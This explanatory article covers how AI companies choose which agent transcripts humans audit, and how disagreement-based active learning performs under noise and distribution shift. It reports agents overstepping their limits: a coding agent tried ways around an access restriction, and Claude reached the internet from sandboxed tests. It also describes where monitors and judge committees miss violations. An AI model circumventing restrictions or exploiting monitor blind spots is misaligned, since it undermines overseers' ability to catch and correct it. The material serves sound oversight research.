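# Choosing which AI transcripts humans audit under a fixed labelling budget: disagreement-based selection and distribution shift

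## What is a human audit of AI transcripts with a fixed labelling budget?

In a human audit of AI transcripts, people read records of a deployed AI model's work and decide whether the model broke a safety policy. Each record, or transcript, is the full log of one interaction, including any reasoning and tool calls that the operator logged. A tool call is a command the model uses to search files, run code or send data. The human verdict on a transcript is its label, either violation or no violation. A transcript counts as a violation if a careful human auditor would label it as breaking the safety policy in force. Because reading takes time, an auditor can label only a fixed number of transcripts in a given period, called the labelling budget. A widely used model produces far more transcripts than any such budget covers, so a person or procedure has to choose which ones people read.

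Computer scientists have studied this kind of choice for decades under the name active learning. One well-studied family of methods keeps a set of classifiers that fit all the labels so far, and asks a person to label a case only when those classifiers disagree about it. Under certain conditions, these methods need far fewer labels than choosing cases at random. Those conditions usually include a stable stream of cases, but deployment is rarely stable because users find new uses for a model and operators replace models and rewrite policies.

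### From log to reader

AI companies already run roughly this kind of audit on their own agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the 2026 winter fellowship of the research organisation GovAI, describes the usual pipeline. The company logs what its agents do, and a separate AI model, the monitor, reads the transcripts and flags suspicious ones. Human reviewers then read the flagged transcripts, judge whether they are concerning and decide how to respond. Monitoring and review happen "offline", after the agent has acted, so they can uncover harm but cannot block the action.

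In March 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, described how it monitors the coding agents that work inside the company. Tarre (2026) reported the figures in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. The monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own language models. It receives the whole session, including the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) and the output of its tools. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, it assigns a category and a severity level and alerts staff to suspicious cases. The 30 minutes do not include the time staff take to reach a verdict.

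Over five months, this monitor processed tens of millions of trajectories, which are complete transcripts of an agent's work. Less than 0.1% of traffic was outside its coverage, mainly in custom or local set-ups. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from OpenAI's red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke misbehaviour. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming.

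Spread over five months, 1,000 alerts come to six or seven a day, or about one for every few tens of thousands of trajectories. According to a security blog's reading of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the latest risk assessment from the company that makes the Claude models, about 50 trajectories a week, or seven a day, reach manual review there after an automatic second stage filters out false alarms. The two rates look similar, but an alert at one company may not be equivalent to a case for manual review at the other.

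A 2026 search by Anthropic illustrates how many more transcripts are logged than people can read. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet during tests that should have had no connection to it. A first pass for traces such as public IP addresses flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those, since a team of people reading 1,000 a day would have needed 25 years. An earlier, narrower scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, and Anthropic noticed the omission only while assembling files for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

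Labelling transcripts takes hours of reading, and *Clio* (2024), which presents a system that uses AI assistants to summarise how people use Claude, notes that this reading is also repetitive and sometimes distressing. The paper already cited a volume of millions of messages a day. Companies have responded by placing more automatic steps ahead of the reader. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four that come before the human response: activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal computations, then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. This wider coverage makes the selection problem larger unless the company also hires more readers.

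### What the companies publish about it

In every pipeline of this kind, the monitor largely determines which transcripts people see. Tarre notes that OpenAI considers this an advantage because it spares staff a broader human review of their conversations. But a violation the monitor misses usually receives no label. The absence of top-severity alerts at OpenAI could therefore mean either that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed the worst cases. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem, saying that it cannot yet measure with confidence how often its monitor misses misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic.

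Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that testers write to contain the harmful actions a misaligned model might take. GovAI found that outsiders cannot judge from the published results how well the pipelines work, and it knew of no other company that had published anything on the subject. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag a synthetic attack, but not how often the later filters discard a flagged attack before it reaches a human. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported independently. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only blatant cases. Suppose agents commit 100 violations, employees report the 10 most obvious, and the monitor flags those 10 plus 20 others. The monitor has then flagged everything employees reported but missed 70 of the 100 violations.

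GovAI asks companies for the fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the fraction of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. Multiplying the three fractions gives the share of attacks that the whole pipeline catches. If monitoring covers 90% of attacks, 60% of the covered attacks reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 80% of those, the pipeline catches 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 43%. A company that published only the 90% figure would make its pipeline seem much more effective than it is. The estimate also depends on how realistic the synthetic attacks are, and GovAI recommends that they resemble what a real misaligned model would do. OpenAI's monitor, for example, had a perfect score on a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but the company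 warned that the test is in several respects easier for the monitor than real deployment.

Later outside reviews raised questions about coverage. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks with the company's systems, and one of their main aims was to estimate the monitored fraction. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did not have that kind of access for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it made no redactions.

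### What a label is for

Suppose one million transcripts arrive every day and the auditor has a budget of 1,000 human labels a day, so people read one transcript in a thousand. Even this budget is generous, because at ten minutes per label it takes about 21 people working eight-hour days. Ten minutes is also a short time to review an agent's work, since the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours.

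Suppose also that a monitor has scored every transcript, and that the day's traffic falls into the bands below. The violation counts are invented, and a real auditor would not know them.

| Monitor's score | Transcripts | Violations among them | Violations found if all 1,000 labels go here |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 800 | 400 on average |
| Low | 997,000 | 300 | 0.3 on average |
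| All traffic, at random | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 2 on average |

Which transcripts to label depends on the auditor's aim. For finding individual violations, the best choice is the top band, where nine in ten labelled transcripts contain something to act on. The pipelines at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly work this way. Even a single find can be valuable. Tarre describes a case in which a coding agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction before complying. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to the wording of its own developer prompt and rewrote it. Similar incidents then became less frequent but did not stop.

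Labels from the top band are less useful to an auditor who wants to improve the monitor, because the monitor is already right there nine times out of ten and most labels would only confirm its answer. In the middle band, the monitor's score is a poor guide to whether a transcript is a violation, so each label helps to settle where the boundary between violations and non-violations should be. These labels improve the monitor most when its developers retrain it, and the theory of disagreement-based selection is mainly about this use. The auditor finds fewer than half as many violations this way as in the top band, but hopes that the retrained monitor will make fewer mistakes. Auditing only the middle band also misses the 300 violations to which the monitor gave confidently low scores.

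The remaining purpose is to estimate how often violations occur, and the obvious ways of choosing transcripts are bad for this. An auditor who reads the whole top band and finds 900 violations has learned nothing about the other 999,000 transcripts. If violations in the low band rose tenfold overnight, from 300 to 3,000, the top band would look the same. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would contain two violations on average before the change and nearly five after. An auditor could not reliably detect that difference from one day's labels, but could from a month's, which would include about 60 violations at the old rate and 140 at the new one. Whether labels collected for another purpose can also yield an estimate depends on how the auditor chose the transcripts. Companies want such estimates. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes monitoring during deployment among its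 ways of measuring alignment, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

Auditors disagree about the value of reading random samples. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier model. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find a way to sample a model's behaviour when the model does not think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the AI research lab Transluce, was not convinced by random samples of interactions because they do not let an auditor anticipate new problems before they happen. Steinhardt is right about that, but there is no simpler way to learn how often known kinds of violation occur in present traffic.

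Chiodo also remarked that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none, since either way "they can't get anything done". Chiodo was arguing for access to a company's people as well as its data, but the same problem arises with the million transcripts unless the auditor has a good way of picking the thousand.

### Terms from statistics

A classifier is any rule that takes a transcript and returns one of the two answers, violation or not. A monitor that produces scores becomes a classifier once somebody sets a threshold and treats every score above it as a violation. In symbols, write *x* for a transcript, *y* for its correct label (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise) and *h* for a classifier, so that *h*(*x*) is the classifier's answer. The error rate of *h* is the share of transcripts on which it gives the wrong answer:

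err(*h*) = P(*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*).

The base rate is the share of all transcripts that are violations, P(*y* = 1). In the invented day above, it is 2,000 in a million, or 0.2%. Readers need to consider the two quantities together, because a classifier that never flags anything would have an error rate of only 0.2% on that day, and at low base rates false alarms can easily outnumber real violations.

The correct label is an idealisation, because real reviewers make mistakes and change their minds. Researchers call the resulting inconsistency label noise. For example, in July 2026 Anthropic described the first three of its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept saying it believed it was in a simulation. After a fuller analysis of the same transcripts, the company concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and behaved recklessly.

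Random sampling gives every transcript the same chance of being labelled, regardless of its content. Active selection applies a query rule, which uses a transcript's content and the labels collected so far to determine whether to ask a person to label it. A simple query rule sends reviewers the highest-scoring transcripts, and a more elaborate one sends only those on which classifiers disagree.

Most guarantees about query rules assume that transcripts are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every transcript, whether from today or last month, comes from the same underlying mix. "Independent" means that knowing one transcript gives no information about the next beyond what the mix already gives. Real logs fit neither condition well. For example, one of Anthropic's four incidents consisted of four runs of the same evaluation, all attacking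 the same target. An auditor who had labelled one run would have had a fair idea of what the others contained, so labelling all four would give less information than labelling four unrelated sessions.

The mix can change in two ways that matter here. Under covariate shift, the distribution of transcripts, P(*x*), changes, but the probability that a given transcript contains a violation, P(*y* | *x*), does not. If a company opens a coding agent to the public, it will see more transcripts in which a model deletes files, but deleting a stranger's files without permission is still a violation. A change of audience may be enough to cause covariate shift. Steinhardt's team at Transluce found that frontier models tended to answer more cautiously when they took the user for an employee of an AI lab, although the effects were small on average. A monitor trained on staff conversations would therefore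 receive a somewhat different mix of transcripts in public use.

Concept drift is a change in the correct label for some kinds of transcript, so that P(*y* | *x*) changes. Suppose an operator has allowed its agents to open accounts on outside websites and then forbids it. A transcript in which an agent opens such an account was acceptable under the old policy, but an identical transcript is a violation under the new one. Neither the monitor's scores nor a count of which kinds of transcript are arriving would reveal the change. Only a new human label on such a transcript, or someone who knows that the policy has changed, would reveal it. Both kinds of change can also happen at once, as when an operator releases a new agent and rewrites the policy for it in the same week.

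## How does a disagreement-based rule choose which transcripts to label?

A disagreement-based rule sends a transcript to a person only when the classifiers that fit the labels so far disagree about it. When they all agree, the rule records their shared answer and nobody reads the transcript.

*Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) proposed the first general rule of this kind, now called CAL after their initials. CAL assumes that human labels contain no mistakes and that a single candidate is right about every transcript. Neither assumption holds in a real audit, but most of the more robust methods are modifications of CAL.

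### The version space and the disagreement region

Write *H* for the set of candidate classifiers, for example all the possible cut-offs on a monitor's score. After people have labelled *n* transcripts, the version space *V* is the set of candidates that agree with every label:

*V* = {*h* in *H* : *h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for *i* = 1, …, *n*}.

The disagreement region is the set of transcripts on which at least two members of the version space differ:

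DIS(*V*) = {*x* : *h*(*x*) ≠ *h*′(*x*) for some *h* and *h*′ in *V*}.

A transcript is in the agreement region only if every remaining classifier gives it the same label. If 9,999 remaining classifiers label it "no violation" and one labels it "violation", it is in the disagreement region and a person has to read it.

Under CAL's assumptions, auditors can safely skip transcripts in the agreement region. The perfect classifier never contradicts a label, so it always stays in the version space, and any answer shared by every classifier in that space must be correct. The remaining classifiers can therefore make mistakes only inside the disagreement region. If 3% of traffic falls there, each of them has an error rate of at most 3%.

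CAL handles transcripts one at a time, as follows:

1. Receive the next transcript, *x*.
2. Check whether some remaining classifier labels *x* a violation and whether some other remaining classifier labels it no violation.
3. If both exist, request a human label and discard every classifier that gave the other answer.
4. If only one answer has any support, record it as the inferred label and discard nothing.

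Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes a way to carry out step 2 without listing all the remaining classifiers, which could be an enormous set. The auditor adds *x* to the labelled data as a violation and trains a classifier to fit all the labels, then repeats the training with *x* as a non-violation. If both runs find a perfect fit, *x* is in the disagreement region. If only one does, the auditor infers the label used for *x* in that run.

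Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, notes that researchers call such methods "mellow" because they treat a transcript as either informative or uninformative and do not rank the informative ones. This is a drawback for an auditor with a fixed budget. If 50,000 of the day's transcripts fall in the disagreement region and people can read 1,000, CAL provides no basis for choosing which 1,000 to read.

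### A worked example with a cut-off

Suppose a monitor gives each transcript a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and every transcript scoring at or above some cut-off is a violation. The cut-off is 0.62, but the auditor knows only that it lies between 0 and 1. A "no violation" label on a transcript rules out all cut-offs at or below its score, and a "violation" label rules out all cut-offs above it. The table shows how CAL handles ten invented transcripts.

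| Transcript | Score | What CAL does | Label | Cut-offs still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | Requests a label | No violation | Above 0.30, up to 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | Requests a label | Violation | Above 0.30, up to 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.15 | Infers the label | No violation | Unchanged |
| 4 | 0.55 | Requests a label | No violation | Above 0.55, up to 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.91 | Infers the label | Violation | Unchanged |
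| 6 | 0.70 | Requests a label | Violation | Above 0.55, up to 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.42 | Infers the label | No violation | Unchanged |
| 8 | 0.60 | Requests a label | No violation | Above 0.60, up to 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.85 | Infers the label | Violation | Unchanged |
| 10 | 0.58 | Infers the label | No violation | Unchanged |

At the start, CAL requests a label for almost any score. After the second label, it requests one only for scores between 0.30 and 0.80, and after the eighth transcript, only for scores between 0.60 and 0.70. People have read five of the ten transcripts, and CAL has correctly inferred the labels of the other five.

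Label requests quickly become rare as more transcripts arrive. CAL requests a label for the *t*-th transcript only if its score falls between the highest-scoring non-violation and the lowest-scoring violation so far. The new transcript must therefore be either the closest of all *t* transcripts to the true cut-off from below or the closest from above. If the transcripts are independent and come from the same mix, all *t* are equally likely to hold a given position, so the newest has a 1/*t* chance of holding each one. This gives a probability of about 2/*t* that CAL requests the *t*-th label, which is 2% for the hundredth transcript and two in a million for the millionth.

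Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of labels for a million transcripts:

2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 2 × 14.4 = 28.8.

The formula overstates the first few terms (it gives the first transcript a probability of 2), and correcting them brings the total to between 27 and 28 if half the transcripts lie above the cut-off. So people would read about 28 transcripts, and CAL would infer the labels of the rest. Dasgupta points out that a binary search would need only about 20. A binary search sorts all million transcripts by score, requests the label of the middle one, and repeats this with the half that still contains the cut-off. CAL needs a few more labels because it takes the transcripts in the order they arrive.

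A single cut-off is close to the best case. With richer sets of classifiers, the disagreement region may shrink much more slowly, and the disagreement coefficient measures how quickly it shrinks.

### Mistaken labels and imperfect classifiers

CAL permanently discards a classifier after one contradictory label, so a single reviewer mistake can cause lasting errors. Suppose a reviewer had wrongly labelled transcript 4, which scored 0.55, as a violation. CAL would then keep only cut-offs between 0.30 and 0.55, discarding the true one, 0.62, and would wrongly infer that transcripts 8 and 10 were violations. Later labels could not correct the error, because CAL would request them only for scores between 0.30 and 0.55, where correct labels would move the estimate up towards 0.55 but never past it. The auditor would also get no warning, because CAL requests a label only when each possible answer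 is consistent with at least one remaining classifier, so the labels never visibly contradict one another.

Human reviewers disagree too often for such a rule. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two people used the same codebook to classify how AI models respond when a user disagrees with them, and they agreed 77.5% of the time. If each case has one correct answer, at least one of the two was wrong in the other 22.5%, so their average error rate was at least 11%. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a response contained an explicit apology, which suggests that a clear policy helps. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five human raters gave the same verdict on only about a quarter of the items. Neither task was a safety audit, but safety audits have label noise too.

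Even perfect reviewers are not enough if no candidate classifier is perfect. In the earlier invented example of a day's traffic, 300 violations had low scores, so every cut-off makes some mistakes.

Noise-tolerant methods therefore discard a classifier only when it is clearly worse than the best one. *Agnostic Active Learning*, by Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, introduced A², the first active learner that works under arbitrary noise. A² calculates a range of plausible error rates for each classifier and discards a classifier only if its whole range lies above another's. For example, A² would discard a classifier with a range of 6–10% if another had a range of 2–5%, but would keep one with a range of 4–8%.

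The method that Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, proposed needs no explicit list of classifiers. For each new transcript, it trains the best classifier that calls the transcript a violation and the best one that does not. If one has a much lower error rate than the other on the data so far, the method infers that classifier's label. Otherwise it requests a human label. In simplified form, a classifier *h* stays in the version space after *t* transcripts as long as

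errₜ(*h*) ≤ errₜ(*h*ₜ) + Δₜ,

where errₜ is the error rate on those transcripts, *h*ₜ is the classifier with the lowest error rate, and Δₜ is an allowance for bad luck, or slack, which shrinks as data accumulate.

Some of the inferred labels will be wrong, and the method trains on them anyway. Dasgupta explains that these errors don't change the ranking of the classifiers still in the version space, because those classifiers all agree with every inferred label. A wrong label therefore shifts all their measured error rates by the same amount.

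*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) describes a method that requests a label for each transcript with a probability *p*, which depends on how widely the remaining classifiers' predictions differ. If the classifiers' scores for a transcript range from 0.2 to 0.5, for example, *p* could be 0.3. Each labelled transcript counts 1/*p* times in training, or about 3.3 times here, to make up for similar transcripts that nobody read.

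The price of this caution is that weak classifiers stay in the version space for a long time. In the version that Beygelzimer and colleagues analyse, the slack is

Δₜ = √((8/*t*) ln(2*t*(*t* + 1)|*H*|²/δ)),

where |*H*| is the number of candidates and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 1,000 possible cut-offs and δ at 5%, the slack is 50 percentage points after 1,000 transcripts, about 6 after 100,000 and about 2 after a million. For the first thousand transcripts, the method can discard hardly anything. Beygelzimer and colleagues name loose bounds of this kind as one reason why earlier noise-tolerant algorithms had seen no practical use. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, later removed the version space altogether, which made the method cheaper to run and less brittle.

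### Uncertainty sampling

A modern monitor is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can list all the networks that fit a given set of labels. Dasgupta's two training runs do not help much either, because a large network can fit either label on almost any new transcript. Both runs would usually succeed, so CAL would request nearly every label. Cohn and colleagues warned in 1994, when networks were tiny, that with complex classifiers the disagreement region may cover everything until the learner is already accurate, by which point the method is no longer needed.

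Practitioners use substitutes that take less computation. The most common is uncertainty sampling, according to *LLM on a Budget* (2025). The auditor trains one classifier, requests a label for the transcript the classifier is least certain about, retrains the classifier and repeats. For a monitor with a cut-off at 0.5, this would be the transcript with the score closest to 0.5. Researchers also call the method margin-based querying when they measure uncertainty by closeness to the boundary.

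This measures one classifier's doubt, whereas CAL looks for disagreement among all the classifiers that the data still allow. Dasgupta uses an example with four groups of cases to show how much the difference can matter. In terms of suspicion scores, the groups could look like this:

| Group | Share of traffic | Scores | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | Near 0 | No violations |
| B | 5% | Around 0.3 | All violations |
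| C | 5% | Around 0.5 | Violations in the upper half only |
| D | 45% | Near 1 | All violations |

Suppose the auditor begins by labelling ten random transcripts. There is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all of them come from A and D. The first classifier then puts its cut-off about halfway between those groups, in the middle of C. The auditor labels the transcripts closest to the cut-off, which are all in C, and the cut-off settles at the point in C where violations begin. From then on, every query falls in C. The classifier confidently treats B as harmless, and its error rate stays at 5% however many labels the auditor adds. A cut-off between A and B would misclassify only the lower half of C, which is 2.5% of traffic.

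A noise-tolerant disagreement-based rule avoids this problem. After ten labels from A and D, every cut-off between those groups is still possible. The remaining classifiers disagree about B, so the rule sends some transcripts from B to a reviewer.

The original CAL would not be reliable here, because no cut-off is perfect. If a transcript from B arrives first, its label rules out every cut-off above it, and CAL ends up with the better classifier. If one from the lower half of C arrives first, CAL discards the better cut-offs and never requests a label for any transcript in B. Since B is twice as large as the lower half of C, CAL would end up with the worse classifier one time in three. The method of Dasgupta and colleagues keeps both kinds of cut-off until there is enough evidence to choose between them.

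In *Active Learning*, Langford presents the same four groups and adds that the problem occurs in practice. Cohn and colleagues had already produced it with a small neural network that had to learn two separate triangles. The first random sample contained no positive examples from one of the triangles. After ten rounds of querying points where its output was uncertain, the network had still not learned that triangle.

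Margin-based querying can also fail after a lucky start. Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang proved that, for logistic regression on high-dimensional data, it can do worse than random labelling even when the labels contain no noise and the queries cluster around the best possible boundary.

### Committees of monitors and language-model judges

The other common substitute is a committee of several classifiers, whose disagreements determine which transcripts people read. In the original version, query by committee, the members are drawn at random from the version space. If a share *q* of the remaining classifiers classifies a transcript as a violation, two random members disagree about it with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 50% for an even split and about 2% when only one classifier in a hundred differs from the rest. CAL would select the transcript for labelling in both cases, whereas a committee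 is more likely to select transcripts that split the classifiers evenly.

Today's committees are usually language models that receive the same instructions. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models label 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions using an early codebook. They measured disagreement by vote entropy, which is zero when all the models choose the same label and rises as their votes spread out. Experts then labelled contested cases and explained their reasoning, and a language model revised the codebook accordingly. With the new codebook, models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a codebook that experts had spent six months revising. This comparison covers the whole workflow, so it does not show how much choosing cases by disagreement contributed. For public comments on policy, *When Models Disagree*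 (2026) adds a second round in which four models see one another's labels and may revise their own. People then focus on the comments where the models still disagree.

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, also considered the reasons models give. They ran five copies of one model on 1,000 online comments, instructing each copy to take a different perspective, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Their method gives particular weight to comments on which the copies gave similar reasons but reached opposite conclusions. It scored 0.72 at identifying the comments that had most divided human annotators, against 0.66 for vote entropy, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When all five copies received identical instructions, it no longer outperformed a simpler measure based only on how much the reasons differed.

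Comments that divide people may well deserve human judgement, but they are hard to use for training a monitor because the label depends partly on who reads them. Dasgupta makes a related point about noise close to the boundary, which makes a growing share of the labels the rule requests unreliable as the disagreement region shrinks.

A more serious difference concerns the transcripts on which the committee agrees. Under CAL's assumptions, agreement proves that the inferred label is right, because the perfect classifier is one of those agreeing. A committee of language models may contain no such member, and its members often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts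 this into the number of independent voters that would carry the same information:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

The nine models gave the same answer on 319 questions, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong. A rule that sends only disagreements to people would have accepted all 29 errors. Adding more models with similarly correlated errors would not help much, because the formula never exceeds 1/0.391, or about 2.6 voters.

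These questions were not about safety, but language models share blind spots on safety too. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human raters and found that both models recorded far fewer safety events than the people did. If both models miss the same event, they don't disagree about it, so a disagreement-based rule won't flag it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges often contradict one another about the same input, and do so more on some safety criteria than on others. An auditor who selects transcripts by disagreement would therefore read more transcripts under some criteria than others, even if violations were equally common under all of them.

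An auditor can improve a committee by choosing judges that add information. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, use a small set of human labels to test whether a new judge improves on the predictions of those already chosen, and they drop judges that duplicate the rest. On a set of attempts to make models produce harmful output, their method used an average of 2.3 judges per case and came close to the accuracy of combining all seven. An auditor running such a test needs human labels for some transcripts on which the judges agree, because otherwise the test cannot reveal mistakes that all the judges share.

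## How many labels does the rule save, and on what conditions?

In the best case, a disagreement-based rule needs only a fixed number of extra labels to halve a monitor's error rate, while random sampling needs twice as many labels in total. The saving depends on how fast the disagreement region shrinks and how good the best available classifier is. If labels are unreliable or even the best classifier makes errors, the rule usually reduces the number of labels only by a constant factor. With some kinds of classifier, it can save no labels. Theorists state these results as bounds on label complexity, the number of labels a method needs to reach a given error rate with a given confidence.

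### The disagreement coefficient

Steve Hanneke introduced the disagreement coefficient in 2007 to analyse A². Write *h*⋆ for the best classifier in *H*, and let the distance between two classifiers be the share of traffic on which their answers differ. The classifiers within distance *r* of the best one are then

*B*(*r*) = {*h* in *H* : P(*h*(*x*) ≠ *h*⋆(*x*)) ≤ *r*}.

Each of these differs from *h*⋆ on at most a share *r* of traffic. But they may differ from it on different transcripts, so their disagreement region can be much larger than *r*. The disagreement coefficient θ is the largest ratio between the two at any radius:

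θ = sup over *r* > 0 of P(DIS(*B*(*r*))) / *r*.

Suppose the labels contain no mistakes and every remaining classifier disagrees with a perfect one on at most 1% of transcripts. If θ is 2, at most 2% of transcripts still need labels. If θ is 50, as many as half could still need them.

*Rates of Convergence in Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) shows that θ is 2 for cut-offs on a monitor's score. In the earlier example, the true cut-off was 0.62. Another cut-off is within distance 1% of it if at most 1% of transcripts score between the two. Such cut-offs can lie on either side, so together they disagree about the 1% of traffic scoring just above 0.62 and the 1% just below. The share of traffic they disagree about is twice the radius at every small radius, however the scores are spread, because distance is measured by the share of transcripts and not by points on the score scale.

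Monitors that combine several features have larger disagreement coefficients (θ). A linear separator multiplies each of *d* features by a weight, adds up the results and flags the transcript if the total is above zero. If transcripts are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in *d* dimensions, Hanneke's bounds put θ between (π/4)√*d* and π√*d*, or about 8 to 31 for 100 features. Tilting the boundary slightly changes few answers, but it can tilt in many directions. Together, these tilts affect a band along the whole boundary, and in many dimensions that band holds a large share of the sphere.

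θ can change a lot with the traffic, and real transcripts are not spread evenly over a sphere. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, studies linear separators on a family of distributions with tails from light to heavy. If the tails are light enough, θ grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the auditor's target error rate. For the heaviest tails it grows in proportion to 1/ε, so the disagreement region can still cover a fixed share of traffic when every remaining classifier is nearly perfect. Mixed traffic is less of a problem, because by one of Hanneke's lemmas θ on a mixture is at most the sum of its values on the parts. If θ is 6 on coding sessions and 10 on customer chats, it is at most 16 on any mixture of the two.

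Decision trees, which classify a transcript through a series of yes-or-no questions, show how large θ can get. In *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026) proved that for trees of limited depth, θ grows only like a power of the logarithm of the number of transcripts, provided that no path through the tree tests the same feature twice and the data fill a regular grid. They also constructed a case without the grid, in which all the data lie on a line and, for each transcript, one tree flags only that transcript. If no transcript is a violation, each of these trees makes only one mistake, but together they disagree about every transcript. With a million transcripts, θ is a million, and CAL has to request every label.

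### The bound without noise

If the labels contain no mistakes and some candidate classifier is perfect, CAL reaches an error rate of ε with about

θ · *d* · log(1/ε)

labels, while random sampling needs about *d*/ε. In these bounds *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of transcripts that the candidate classifiers can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for cut-offs, because no cut-off can flag the lower-scoring of two transcripts and pass the higher-scoring one. For linear separators of the kind just described, it equals the number of features.

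The formula closely matches the earlier example, in which CAL processed a million transcripts. With θ = 2, *d* = 1 and an error rate of one in a million, the formula gives 2 × ln(1,000,000), or 27.6 labels. Counting the label requests directly gave between 27 and 28.

Hanneke's proof works in rounds. Suppose that the disagreement region currently holds a share *D* of traffic.

1. CAL labels the next batch of transcripts that fall in the region. These are random draws from the region, so the ordinary theory of random sampling applies there. With a batch of about θ*d* labels, ignoring constants and logarithms, every classifier that fits them all has an error rate of at most 1/(2θ) within the region.
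2. The remaining classifiers make no mistakes outside the region. Their error rate on all traffic is therefore at most *D*/(2θ).
3. They now all lie within distance *D*/(2θ) of the perfect classifier. By the definition of θ, their new disagreement region holds at most θ times that distance, which is *D*/2.
4. CAL repeats the process with the smaller region. After about log₂(1/ε) rounds the region holds less than a share ε of traffic, so no remaining classifier has a higher error rate than that.

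With θ = 2 and a disagreement region that holds 8% of traffic, one round reduces the error rate to 2% and the region to 4% of traffic. Each round needs about the same number of labels, but later rounds must skip many more transcripts to find them. CAL therefore reduces the number of transcripts people have to read, but still needs a large supply to select from.

The constants in the theorem are too large for planning a budget. In full, Hanneke's guarantee after *n* labels is

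err ≤ 2 exp(−*n* / (12θ(*d* ln(22θ) + ln(3*n*/δ)))),

with δ as before. For a cut-off with an error rate of at most 0.1% and 95% confidence, this requires about 2,900 labels. Random sampling gives the same assurance with about 3,700, since the chance that none of them falls in the nearest 0.1% of traffic on one side or the other of the true cut-off is then 5%. But CAL would request only about 16 labels while processing those 3,700 transcripts. At an error rate of one in a million, the theorem requires about 5,800 labels and random sampling 3.7 million. So the bound describes well how the cost grows, but it greatly overstates how many labels CAL will request.

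### When no classifier is perfect

Let ν be the error rate of the best candidate classifier, and let ε now mean the excess error, the amount by which the chosen classifier's error rate exceeds ν. The standard bound for noise-tolerant rules, which Soltani Moakhar and colleagues quote from a 2014 survey by Hanneke, is roughly

θ*d*(ν²/ε² + log(1/ε)).

Random sampling needs about *d*(ν/ε² + 1/ε) labels. When ν is much larger than ε, the first term dominates in both cases, and the rule needs about θν times as many labels as random sampling. If θ is 2 and ν is 5%, that is about a tenth as many.

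The extra factor of ν arises because noise stops the disagreement region from shrinking to nothing. Two classifiers with error rates of about ν can make their mistakes on different transcripts, and so differ on up to 2ν of traffic. The region may then stop shrinking at about 2θν of traffic. To compare such classifiers, the rule has to process about *d*ν/ε² transcripts, as many as random sampling would label, but it requests labels only for those in the region. Multiplying the number of transcripts by the region's size and dropping the 2 gives θ*d*ν²/ε² labels.

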